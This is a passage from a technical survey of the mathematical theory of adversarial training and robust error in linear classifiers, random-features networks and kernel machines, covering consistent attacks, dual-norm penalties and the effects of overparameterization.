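So far all features have had the same variance and the adversary has treated them alike. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2025), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, introduced the Block Feature Model to relax both conditions. It divides the features into groups, and each group has four numbers: the variance ψ of its features, the typical size of the hidden weights on them, the adversary's freedom to move them, Υ, and the weight Δ that training gives to defending them. The attack is an ℓ2 attack with a stretched ball, so the adversary can move features with a large Υ further. If Σ_x and Σ_υ are the diagonal matrices of the ψ and Υ values, the robust error is again the integral above, with ρ computed in the geometry of Σ_x and

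t = ε √(θᵀΣ_υθ) / √(θᵀΣ_xθ).

The usefulness of a group of features is the average of the label y times the group's contribution to the hidden score, and its robustness is the same average after the worst attack. If the adversary can move all features equally, those with low variance are the least robust, because a change of fixed size is large compared with their natural spread.

Suppose two groups are equally useful, their features have standard deviations 1 and 1/3, and the adversary has an ordinary ℓ2 budget. A classifier with θ = θ\* has no standard error, but its t is √5 ε. A classifier that ignores the second, more fragile group has a standard error of 25%, t = ε, and a robust error of Φ(ε)². Using both groups gives the lower robust error at ε = 0.1 (17.7% against 29.1%), but ignoring the fragile group gives a much lower one at ε = 0.5 (47.8% against 73.6%).

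How adversarial training makes this choice is easiest to see with unlimited data. From the equations of Tanner and colleagues, the trained weight on a feature is then proportional to

θ\*_j / (A + BΔ/ψ),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on the loss and the training budget. Defence thus shrinks the weights on features whose Δ is large relative to their variance. With a single group, the denominator is the same for every feature and only the length of θ changes. Accordingly, they proved that in a one-group model the benefit of adversarial training vanishes at a rate of 1/α. Models with identical features, including most of those in the previous sections under ℓ2 attack, cannot show any lasting effect of it.

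The effect persists with two or more groups. Moving the defence toward the less robust group lowers the boundary error and raises the standard error, so the total may rise or fall. The claim in the paper's proposition that the total always falls for a small enough test budget cannot be right when the shift raises the standard error, because robust and standard error are equal at ε = 0. Defending all features equally did well in the paper's simulations. According to the formula, this is because equal Δ already shrinks the low-variance features the most.

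If the adversary mainly moves features that the hidden rule ignores, any weight the classifier puts on them is noise from the training set, and removing it cannot harm accuracy. Tanner and colleagues found that a large enough training budget then brought the boundary error to zero, so the robust error equalled the standard error. When the attack is strongest along θ\*, defending against it means discarding useful signal, and the robust error is lowest at one particular training budget.

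Their simulations with 1,000 features agreed well with the predicted curves. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), with good results from both a uniform defence and one inversely proportional to each direction's variance. Based on the model, a reasonable starting point is a uniform defence with its budget tuned on held-out data, unless the practitioner knows which directions carry no information about the class.

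### A penalty in the dual norm

An ordinary penalty on the weights does not reproduce adversarial training exactly. Tanner and colleagues found that the result depended on the training budget even when the features were identical and the penalty strength was tuned for the lowest standard error. Combining a penalty with adversarial training requires choosing the penalty's norm. Vilucchio and colleagues added λ‖θ‖_r^r to the adversarial logistic loss and derived the limits of the three numbers for every r ≥ 1 and every ℓp attack with p > 1. The final version of their paper appeared in April 2026.

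For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty that matches the dual norm is ℓ1 (r = 1). With noiseless labels, a budget of 0.2/√d and the best λ for each r, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error among r = 1, 2 and 3 when data were scarce, because its boundary error was lower. As α goes to zero, an ℓ2 penalty produces weights that are a dense combination of a few training inputs. These weights look Gaussian, so ‖θ‖₁/(√d ‖θ‖₂) tends to √(2/π), about 0.80, and the boundary error tends to about 6%. With an ℓ1 penalty, the weights become ever sparser and the boundary error goes to zero, roughly like √α in a fit to the solutions of the equations.

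At such small α, both classifiers do poorly, with robust errors near 50% and 56%, so the comparison at larger α matters more. Across the budgets and sampling ratios examined, the largest advantage for ℓ1 was about 10 percentage points, for strong attacks and scarce data, and the largest for ℓ2 was about 4, elsewhere. At α = 1, the best r moved smoothly from 2 toward 1 as the budget grew, so the best penalty for intermediate budgets lay between the two norms. For an ℓ3/2 attack, whose dual norm is ℓ3, the best r moved toward 3. Simulations with 1,000 features and ten random seeds matched the predictions.

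They also proved bounds that hold for any data distribution. These use the Rademacher complexity R of a class of weight vectors, which is the average, over random assignments of +1 and −1 to the training inputs, of how well the best vector in the class can match the signs. With probability at least 1 − η, every θ in the class satisfies

robust error ≤ Ê + 2R + 3√( log(2/η) / (2n) ),

where Ê is the share of training examples whose lowered signed score is at most 1. Under attack, R is at most its bound without an adversary plus

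(ε / (2√n)) · max ‖θ‖_q,

with the maximum taken over the class. Keeping the dual norm small therefore keeps the adversary's contribution small.

The size of the gain depends on the hidden vector θ\*. If θ\* has Gaussian entries, the largest ℓ1 norm is about 0.80√d in the smallest ℓ1 ball containing θ\* and √d in the smallest ℓ2 ball containing it, a reduction of only a fifth. If θ\* has a single nonzero entry, the two values are 1 and √d. The bound is useful only for such comparisons. For weights of length at most 1 under an ℓ2 penalty, the term without an adversary is about 1/√α, so at α = 1 the bound already exceeds 200%. Predicting the actual error requires the exact equations and their Gaussian assumption.

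The same reasoning applies when the perturbation δ is limited to an ellipsoid, δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where M is a positive definite matrix. The matching penalty is then θᵀM⁻¹θ. In a model with two equal blocks of features, training with this penalty gave a lower robust error than training with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty or with θᵀMθ, and the difference grew with the attack budget ε.

Vilucchio and colleagues tested the theory on real data by training linear classifiers on 784-pixel MNIST images of 0s and 1s, with a fixed λ and two ℓ∞ budgets. The ℓ1 penalty did best, as the theory suggests, and they describe the results as closely aligned with the theory. The results support only the ranking of the penalties, and only weakly, because all errors were between roughly 0.2% and 1.3% on 1,000 test images. With that many images, an error of 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points from chance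 alone.

An engineer who knows the sampling ratio, the attack budget and the distribution of the hidden weights could use the equations to choose r and λ together before training. That distribution is rarely known. Without it, the dual norm is a sensible first choice when the attack is strong and data are scarce, and the engineer can choose between it and ℓ2 by comparing robust error on held-out data.

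## Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

At an ℓ2 budget of 1, even the hidden rule θ\* has a robust error of 68.3%, all of it from perturbations that change the true class. The usual robust error counts these as mistakes because it compares the classifier's prediction on the perturbed input with the original label.

Attacks with large budgets can also change the true class of an image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits to resemble digits of other classes and asked people to label the results. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Automated changes of at most 0.3 per pixel succeeded on 21% of the digits, and hand-made changes of at most 0.4 succeeded on 88%. The researchers also tested a network proven to output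 the original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of at most 0.4 per pixel. Its output matched the human label on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it stayed the same when the true class had changed.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) proposes counting a perturbation only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the altered input the same class as the original. If the reference is the rule with the lowest possible standard error, that rule also minimizes any weighted sum of standard error and this adversarial error, so the two errors do not conflict. Under the usual definition of adversarial error, the paper proves this only when no perturbation within the budget changes the best rule's prediction on any input. Gaussian inputs violate that condition, which is why a shifted rule could have a lower robust error than θ\* in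 the previous section.

### Two consistent errors

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact formulas for errors of this kind. They call an attack consistent if it flips the classifier's answer and leaves the true score unchanged, and inconsistent otherwise. For a hidden linear rule the true score is ⟨x, θ\*⟩, so a consistent perturbation must satisfy ⟨δ, θ\*⟩ = 0. Donhauser and colleagues had used the same restriction. It leads to two new measures:

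consistent robust error = P( y⟨x + δ, θ⟩ ≤ 0 for some δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and ⟨δ, θ\*⟩ = 0 ),

consistent boundary error = the share of inputs that the classifier gets right before such an attack and wrong after it.

The adversary may also choose δ = 0, so every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts toward the consistent robust error. That error is therefore the standard error plus the consistent boundary error. It cannot exceed the ordinary robust error, because the adversary has the same budget and fewer perturbations to choose from. Hence

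consistent boundary error ≤ consistent robust error ≤ robust error.

### Only weight outside the true direction counts

Because ⟨δ, θ\*⟩ = 0, subtracting any multiple of θ\* from the weights does not change the effect of the attack: ⟨δ, θ⟩ = ⟨δ, θ − kθ\*⟩ for every number k. Hölder's inequality then bounds the effect by ε‖θ − kθ\*‖_q, and the best bound comes from the k that makes this norm smallest. Let

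D = min over k of ‖θ − kθ\*‖_q,

the distance in the dual norm from θ to the line through θ\*. Convex duality shows that some allowed perturbation achieves the bound, so a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

εD ≥ |⟨x, θ⟩|.

This condition is the same as for an ordinary attack, except that D replaces ‖θ‖_q. For p = 2, D is the length of the part of θ perpendicular to θ\*. For other norms, D can be smaller than the dual norm of that part.

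In the earlier example, θ = (2, −1, 2), the budget is 0.3 and an input of class +1 has score 1.2. An ordinary ℓ∞ adversary lowers the score by 1.5, which flips the prediction. If θ\* points along (1, 1, 1), a consistent adversary must keep the sum of the features fixed. Its best attack raises the second feature by 0.3 and lowers the other two by 0.15 each. This lowers the score by only 0.9, so the prediction stays correct. Here D = 3, whereas the perpendicular part of θ, (1, −2, 1), has an ℓ1 norm of 4.

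The condition suggests defending the classifier by bringing θ closer to the direction of θ\* or by making D small. A learner who does not know θ\* cannot compute D, but ‖θ‖_q is an upper bound on D, which is another reason to penalise the dual norm.

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the score has standard deviation ‖Σ^(1/2)θ‖₂, and so

P( a consistent attack exists ) = 2Φ( εD / ‖Σ^(1/2)θ‖₂ ) − 1.

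This holds in any dimension for fixed weights. Vilucchio and colleagues checked it with as few as 10 features by counting how many of 1,000 random inputs were vulnerable.

The covariance affects adversarial error even if D stays the same. One comparison used two classifiers with equal overlap and length, on inputs whose variance falls off as a power law from one direction to the next. Outside the true direction, one classifier put its weight on the ten directions with the next-highest variance, and the other spread its weight over all the remaining directions. An ℓ2 adversary could shift both classifiers' scores equally, but the second classifier's scores were less spread out, so the adversary could change its predictions on more inputs. Fragile low-variance features had the same effect in the Block Feature Model.

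### Consistent errors of a trained classifier

A learner cannot train against consistent attacks alone without knowing θ\*. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore keep ordinary adversarial training and change only the measure of error. With an ℓ2 penalty and an ℓ2 adversary in training, the learned weights in the proportional limit behave like

θ = mθ\* + r g/√d,

where g is a standard Gaussian vector. The limits of m and r come from the equations that Vilucchio and colleagues derived in the paper on regularization. As before, let ρ = m/√(m² + r²) be the overlap and write the budget as ε = ε₀d^(1/2 − 1/q). If the entries of θ\* are Gaussian too, the best k is m, which removes the whole component along θ\*. After division by the spread of the score, the adversary lowers the signed score by

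t = ε₀c_q with an ordinary attack, and t_c = ε₀c_q √(1 − ρ²) with a consistent one,

where c_q = (E|G|^q)^(1/q) for a standard Gaussian number G. For noiseless labels the limits are

consistent boundary error → 2 ∫₀^(t_c) φ(s) Φ( ρs/√(1 − ρ²) ) ds,

consistent robust error → (1/π) arccos ρ + the same integral.

A consistent attack with budget ε thus causes the same error as an ordinary attack with budget ε√(1 − ρ²). Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that the robust error grows at most in proportion to the budget. The consistent robust error is therefore at least √(1 − ρ²) times the ordinary robust error at the same budget.

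Suppose that ρ = 0.8, which the averaging classifier reaches at α ≈ 2.8. Then √(1 − ρ²) = 0.6, and an ℓ2 attack gives:

| Quantity | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Robust error | 44.4% | 69.4% |
| Consistent robust error | 34.1% | 49.7% |
| Consistent boundary error | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Inputs with a consistent attack | 23.6% | 45.1% |

The last row is larger than the one above it because some attacks would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

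The two robust errors respond very differently to more data. For the averaging classifier at ε = 1:

| α | Standard error | Robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.9% | 77.0% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 68.8% | 44.4% |
| unlimited | 0% | 68.3% | 0% |

With little data, the weights are almost perpendicular to θ\*, and the restriction barely weakens the adversary. As more data increases the overlap, the consistent error falls much faster than the ordinary robust error, so most of the improvement does not show up in the ordinary robust error.

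Vilucchio and colleagues found the same pattern for adversarially trained classifiers. In their simulations with d = 500, averaged over ten runs, the measured errors agreed well with the formulas. All three errors fell steadily as α grew, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. According to their appendix, they tuned the penalty and the training budget for each error, although a figure caption describes training without an adversary. At the same scaled budget ε₀, the ℓ2 attack did more damage because the constant c_q is 1 for an ℓ2 attack and about 0.80 for an ℓ∞ attack.

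The distinction between ordinary and consistent perturbations matters less for a sparse rule. In the experiments of Donhauser and colleagues, where only one feature determined the label, ordinary perturbations of 0.1 per feature could move about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary. But training against either kind gave similar robust errors, because consistency constrains the perturbation in only one of thousands of features.

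### When the learner sees transformed features

So far the learner has seen the same variables that determine the label. To study overparameterization, the use of more features than the problem needs, Vilucchio and colleagues separate the two in a latent variable model. The label depends on d hidden Gaussian variables z through the sign of ⟨z, θ\*⟩. The learner sees K features

x = Fz + u,

where F is a fixed matrix and u is independent noise. The sampling ratio α is still n/d, now counted per hidden variable. The model is a tractable stand-in for a two-layer network with a random, untrained first layer.

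In the main version, with K ≥ d, each of the first d features is one hidden variable plus noise, and the other K − d features are only noise. If the hidden variables have variance 1, the noise in each feature has variance d/K, so a larger K means less noise in the first d features but more useless features. With K < d, only K of the hidden variables appear in the features.

The adversary changes z and must again keep ⟨z, θ\*⟩ fixed. A change δ moves the learner's score by ⟨δ, Fᵀθ⟩, so the condition for a consistent attack becomes

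ε · min over k of ‖Fᵀθ − kθ\*‖_q ≥ |⟨x, θ⟩|.

Weights on the pure-noise features do not appear on the left side, so an adversary cannot exploit them. But they widen the spread of the score, which makes a consistent attack less likely to exist. Vilucchio and colleagues compare this with benign overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data by using directions that hardly affect its predictions.

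The min-max derivation extends to adversarial training in this model, and the replica method gives the same equations. With the training budget and penalty tuned, more data again lowered the ordinary robust error, the consistent boundary error and the consistent robust error. As the number of features per training example rose, the first two stayed roughly constant or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell, and it fell faster with more data. No single ratio of features to hidden variables was best at every α.

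The averaging classifier reproduces these trends and shows where they come from. The law of large numbers gives its errors in this model too, here for α = 4 and an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1:

| K/d | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2% | 20.1% | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| 4 | 24.5% | 23.1% | 47.6% | 65.3% |
| unlimited | 17.8% | 26.5% | 44.4% | 68.8% |

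With more features, the classifier labels more inputs correctly, and the adversary can then make it misclassify some of those inputs. The boundary error rises, but by less than the standard error falls. In their conference abstract, Vilucchio and colleagues mention only a growing vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations, which describes the boundary error but not the consistent robust error.

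For extreme overparameterization they state that both trends reverse. With the logistic loss, an ℓ2 adversary and K growing without bound at fixed α, their proposition gives

consistent robust error ≈ Φ(ε₀) − A e^(−ε₀²/2) √(d/K),

consistent boundary error ≈ Φ(ε₀) − 1/2 + A (1 − e^(−ε₀²/2)) √(d/K),

with a positive constant A. The consistent robust error would eventually rise toward Φ(ε₀) and the boundary error would fall. They suggest that this dependence on the regime may help explain why experiments on overparameterization and robustness contradict one another.

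This reversal is doubtful. The difference between the two expressions is the standard error, which would have to approach 50% as K grows. In the paper's model, the noise in a fresh input's score vanishes in that limit, and the learner can do about as well as one that sees z itself and uses a somewhat stronger penalty. The averaging classifier, the limit of a very strong penalty, ends at a consistent robust error of 44.4% in the table, whereas the proposition would put it at Φ(1), or 84.1%. Simulations support the opposite trends at moderate K, which do not depend on the proposition.

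### A trained network and real images

Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the experiment with a two-layer ReLU network, training both layers. The network had 256 hidden units, which output zero for negative inputs. The data came from the same latent variable model, with d = 1,000 and K between 1,000 and 16,000. They estimated lower bounds on the network's errors using projected gradient descent with 50 steps and five restarts, projecting each step back onto the perturbations that keep the true score fixed. Over ten runs, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error rose with K while the consistent robust error fell, as with linear classifiers. These trends showed no sign of reversing, even at sixteen features per hidden variable.

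They also used images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST and of sandals and ankle boots from FashionMNIST. A random nonlinear map turned each image into 784 hidden variables. They fitted a linear classifier to these variables and replaced the original labels with its predictions, so that the true rule was known. They then trained a second classifier on transformed, noisy features with ℓ∞ adversarial training. Its consistent boundary error increased with the number of features, while its consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. These experiments use real images with artificial labels, and the comparison with the Gaussian theory is only qualitative.

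### Keeping the score and keeping the label

A perturbation can change the true score without changing the true class. For example, with noiseless labels, an input with a true score of 2 stays in class +1 if the adversary lowers that score to 1. The consistent errors exclude such changes, so Vilucchio and colleagues describe these errors as conservative lower bounds on the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. They propose allowing small changes in the true score as an extension.

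For an ℓ2 attack, one can compute how much error the stricter condition leaves out. An adversary who only has to keep the sign of the hidden score can move the input toward the true boundary, stop just short of it, and use the rest of the perturbation budget to move parallel to the boundary. In the example with ρ = 0.8, the error under this attack is 43.1% at ε = 0.5 and 66.2% at ε = 1. Both values are much closer to the ordinary robust error (44.4% and 69.4%) than to the consistent error (34.1% and 49.7%).

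More data does not close this gap. As ρ approaches 1, the label-preserving error tends to

Φ(ε) − e^(−ε²/2)/2,

or 53.8% at ε = 1, although it is zero for θ\* itself. Close to the true boundary, even a slight misalignment of the weights leaves inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the adversary can steer many inputs there. The consistent robust error, by contrast, tends to zero. Its fall with α is therefore good evidence that the classifier is learning to ignore irrelevant directions, but not that it withstands every attack that preserves the class.

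Nobody has a formula for the true rule on real data. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that always places an input closer to inputs of its own class than to inputs of another class is as hard as solving the classification task. People can label individual altered images in place of the true rule, but computing a consistent error would require the true score at every point within the budget.

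## Random-features networks and the limits of tractable models

In every exact formula so far, the adversary's change reached the score through a linear map, so its worst effect was the same on every input. A neural network passes the change through a nonlinear layer. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for one such network in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. Their network does regression, so the formula gives its mean squared error under attack rather than the share of inputs misclassified.

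### A network with a random first layer

The network has N hidden units and computes

f(x) = θ₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + θ_N σ(⟨w_N, x⟩).

Each w_l is a fixed random unit vector, and training adjusts only the output weights θ. This is a random-features model because σ(⟨w_l, x⟩) serve as the features for a linear regression. The activation is a shifted ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), where the constant gives every feature mean zero.

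The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors, and the outputs are y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ plus noise of variance τ², with ‖θ₀‖ = 1. An adversary can perturb each input by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of norm 1 is small next to the length of an input, about √d, but it can change the true response by one standard deviation.

In a random-features network, the number of weights N can vary separately from the input dimension d, whereas a linear model has one weight per input feature. The high-dimensional limit keeps both α = n/d and N/d fixed.

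### The worst change to a nonlinear network

A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, so the only difficulty comes from units whose input changes sign under the perturbation. Let W be the matrix with rows w_l. A perturbation δ of length at most ε shifts the units' inputs by Wδ, which has length at most ‖W‖ε, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For random rows, ‖W‖ stays close to 1 + √(N/d), however large the network is.

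The adversary thus has a bounded total shift to distribute over all N units. At most ‖W‖²ε²/γ² units can move by more than a small threshold γ. The others cross zero only if they started within γ of it, as about a fraction 0.8γ of all units do. With γ = d^(−1/3), both groups are a vanishing fraction of the network. As long as no output weight is unusually large, ignoring them changes the score by an amount of order log(d)/d^(1/6) at most. The worst prediction error is then approximately

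|y − f(x)| + ε‖Σ θ_l w_l‖,

where the sum runs over the active units, those with ⟨w_l, x⟩ > 0.

The active units still depend on x, but their effect averages out. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A unit is therefore active on half of all inputs, and two different units are active together on about a quarter. Squaring the length of the sum and averaging over inputs gives, up to terms that vanish in the limit,

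A² = ¼‖Wᵀθ‖² + ¼‖θ‖².

Hassani and Javanmard prove that the length is close to A for nearly all training inputs. The adversary therefore adds εA to the error whatever the input is, as in a linear model.

Both parts of this argument could fail if the first layer is trained. If training aligned many units with the same direction, ‖W‖ would grow with the size of the network, and a single perturbation could switch a large share of the units at once.

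### Gaussian features in place of nonlinear ones

The activation splits into a linear part and a remainder,

σ(z) = z/2 + 0.301 σ⊥(z),

where σ⊥(z) has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z when z is a standard Gaussian number. Because the directions w_l are nearly perpendicular, the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated, with correlations of order 1/d. Hassani and Javanmard replace them with independent Gaussian noise u, so that the feature vector becomes

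½Wx + 0.301u.

This is an instance of Gaussian universality. The justification uses a central limit theorem for weakly correlated variables to show that the network's output on a fresh input is nearly Gaussian. It also uses an older technique that swaps the original training examples for Gaussian ones and bounds the effect on the trained weights. Earlier proofs for random features did not cover this case because they assumed a smooth, odd activation and no adversary.

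The replacement has to come after the adversary's problem. The noise u does not respond to a change in x, so an adversary attacking the Gaussian model would gain only ε‖Wᵀθ‖/2 and lose the second term of A². Take a network with three hidden units per input feature, trained without an adversary on unlimited data. The correct shift is 1.03ε, whereas attacking the Gaussian model would give 0.86ε. (In the latent variable model of the previous section the noise really is beyond the adversary's reach, so no such term arises.)

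### The min-max theorem with two geometries

For given weights, the two risks are now

standard risk = M² = τ² + ‖½Wᵀθ − θ₀‖² + 0.091‖θ‖²,

robust risk = M² + 2√(2/π) εMA + ε²A².

This is the linear regression formula with M in place of s and A in place of the length of the weights. The remaining training problem is convex and has Gaussian features, and the CGMT reduces it to a max-min problem in five scalars.

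The features are correlated, with covariance ¼WWᵀ + 0.091I, and A measures the weights differently from this covariance. Having two different measures of the weights was the obstacle for correlated features earlier. Here both come from the same matrix WWᵀ, and because the rows of W are random, its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which depends only on N/d. With a trained first layer, one would have to know the eigenvalues that training produced and how their eigenvectors align with θ₀.

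### More parameters and higher risk

Hassani and Javanmard tested the formula with d = 100, n = 300 and a noise variance of 0.5, training by gradient descent on the adversarial loss. The measured risks closely matched the predicted curves. Each point was averaged over either 20 or 100 runs (the paper's text and caption give different numbers). The close match is reassuring because an error term of order log(d)/d^(1/6) is not small at d = 100.

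When the adversary's budget is near zero, the curve shows double descent. The risk peaks at N = n, where the network can just fit every training example, and is lowest for an infinitely wide network. For noiseless data and budgets up to 0.5, the best width is finite, somewhat above n, and wider networks do worse. For budgets of 1 and more, the risk rises with N, peaks at some N greater than n, and then falls, but never back to its starting value. The peak moves to wider networks as the budget grows, as it did for linear regression. More data do not remove the effect at a fixed ratio N/n. Against a weak adversary with ε = 0.1, the risk increases over the whole range of widths in one plot for α = 100 and α = 1,000.

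The starting value, at N/n close to zero, is 1 + τ², the risk of always predicting zero, so at strong budgets the adversarially trained network does worse than a constant. Replacing the network with the linear predictor with weights ½Wᵀθ can only lower M and A, so no network of this kind can have a lower robust risk than the best linear predictor. For ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, that predictor has a risk of 1.499, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero. From ε = 1.02 upward, zero is the best prediction, and any weight that training puts on the features raises the risk. Without noise, the best linear predictor reaches 0.90 at ε = 1, but the trained network still stays above 1.

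Extra units do damage because data are limited. A wide network can represent the same function as a narrower one by setting the extra output weights to zero, so with unlimited data at a fixed N/d, more units could not raise the robust risk. With limited data, the extra units help the network fit noise. Hassani and Javanmard also train without a penalty on the weights. A strong enough penalty would produce the zero predictor, so a network with a well-tuned penalty would never do worse than the zero predictor. This comparison with the zero predictor has no direct counterpart in classification, where only the sign of the output matters.

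Tests on images seem to contradict the theory. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, attacked random-features classifiers on FashionMNIST and two datasets of handwritten characters. With Gaussian first-layer weights, robust accuracy increased steadily with the number of features. They conclude that Hassani and Javanmard's result may not hold in practice, and suspect that the reason is its assumption of uncorrelated input features.

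There is a simpler explanation. Yadav and colleagues trained these classifiers without an adversary and with a penalty, while the theorem describes unpenalized adversarial training. The risk formulas above apply to ordinary training as well, and with unlimited data and τ² = 0.5 they give:

| Hidden units per input feature | Standard risk | Shift A | Robust risk, ε = 0.5 | Robust risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
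| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.86 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.57 | 3.02 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 2.67 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 2.63 |

Here, wider networks have lower robust risk, even with uncorrelated inputs. Whether width helps depends on the training method and the amount of data, and the image experiments did not vary these in a way that would test the theorem.

### Networks that fit their data smoothly

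According to another line of theory, robust networks have to be large. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that, for inputs of length about 1, a two-layer network with m units that fits n noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general version for models whose parameters are not too large. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on the weights for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, with a bound weaker by one logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel in such a network. A function with a small Lipschitz constant therefore has only mild kinks, and there are too few such functions to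 fit random labels.

This does not conflict with the finding that extra units raise the robust risk. The law applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. A predictor that does not fit the data can have a Lipschitz constant as low as zero, as the zero predictor does. Hassani and Javanmard point out that an adversarially trained model may well do better by not fitting its data. The law also gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which a large network may far exceed.

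In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied networks trained without an adversary until they fit all n examples. They measured sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient. For many activations, the sensitivity of random features is at least of order n^(1/6), however many units the network has. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates a trained network by its linearization around the initial weights, reaches the universal law's lower bound on sensitivity when the activation is an even function. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, had already shown that random features that memorize even part of a noisy training set have a typical gradient of at least order √n.

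Bombari and colleagues consider perturbations of a fixed fraction of the input's length, which are much larger than a fixed ε. The true rule ⟨x, θ₀⟩ has a sensitivity of √d by their measure and is not robust either. Their bounds show how sensitivity grows with the size of the problem but do not give the error at a particular perturbation size.

### Kernels and more than two classes

As N grows, a random-features model approaches a kernel machine, whose score is a weighted sum of similarities K(x, x_i) between the input and the training examples. For large N, Hassani and Javanmard's curves therefore approximately describe adversarially trained kernel regression, for one activation and Gaussian inputs. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (2023) derives a limiting formula for the adversarially trained estimator and shows in several examples that the unpenalized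 version overfits. The paper takes the training inputs as given and does not predict an error from the data distribution.

The worst perturbation of a kernel machine generally has no closed form. To train against it, Yadav and colleagues approximate the loss as linear in the perturbation, which adds a multiple of ε‖∇f(x_i)‖_q to the loss on example i. The gradient of the score thus takes the place of the weights in a linear model. The solution is no longer an ordinary kernel machine, and in the two-class case it needs d additional coefficients for every training example.

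Researchers had to rely on attacks to evaluate kernel machines. On KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression had an error under attack of 26.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, while least squares with the same type of kernel had 87.5%. No existing formula predicts such a gap. The attacks are also not always reliable. Classifiers using random features that approximate the Laplacian kernel looked much more robust under gradient-based attacks than under an attack that only queried their outputs.

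With k classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. When the weights are known, the worst case is still easy. An input of class y is vulnerable exactly when, for some other class j,

⟨x, θ_y − θ_j⟩ ≤ ε‖θ_y − θ_j‖_q.

For Gaussian classes, the robust error depends on a limited set of overlaps and dual norms. Adversarial training is harder to analyze because one perturbation changes all k class scores together. The cross-entropy loss weighs these changes against one another, so the worst-case loss has no explicit formula in general. Thrampoulidis and colleagues solved the multi-class problem only without an adversary. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) addresses the more basic question of whether an optimal robust classifier exists. Nobody appears to have published an exact error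 formula for adversarially trained linear classifiers with more than two classes.

### Networks whose first layer is trained

A fixed random first layer cannot adapt to the task. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) describes recent theory in which the first layer takes one or two steps of gradient descent and is then frozen, and ridge regression fits the second layer. That work analyzes standard error, without an adversary.

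Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, have an exact limit for a fully trained first layer. They make three simplifications: the activation is z², the data are unlimited, and the target is a quadratic function xᵀBx plus a constant. Stochastic gradient descent then finds the best approximation to B that m hidden units can represent, which keeps the m largest eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_m of B. Let

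R = (λ₁² + … + λ_m²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The network's mean squared gradient, divided by the target's, tends to R, and its squared error, divided by that of the zero predictor, tends to 1 − R. Any decrease in the error ratio therefore comes with an equal increase in the gradient ratio, which makes the network less robust, until it matches the target. For instance, if all eigenvalues are equal and m = d/2, both ratios are one half. But the mean squared gradient is only a first-order proxy for the risk under attack, so it cannot give a curve of error against attack budget.

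For classification with a trained first layer, the results give orders of magnitude. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study inputs from k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d. They prove that gradient descent makes each hidden unit of a ReLU network respond to an average of the centres in a class, not to a single centre. A perturbation against all the centres of the class at once changes the predicted class at a distance of order √(d/k), whereas a network with one unit per cluster can withstand perturbations of order √d. With 100 clusters, the trained network tolerates about a tenth as much. Labelling each training example with its cluster removes the problem.

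Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse adversarial training itself in a small convolutional network. Each input is made of patches, a few with a strong class feature and many with a weak one that the adversary can overwrite. Ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the weak features, while adversarial training suppresses them in favour of the strong ones. Both papers explain why training fails or succeeds in settings where errors approach extreme values as the problem grows. Neither can be used to predict whether a network's robust error will be 20% or 40%.

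### Linear transformers

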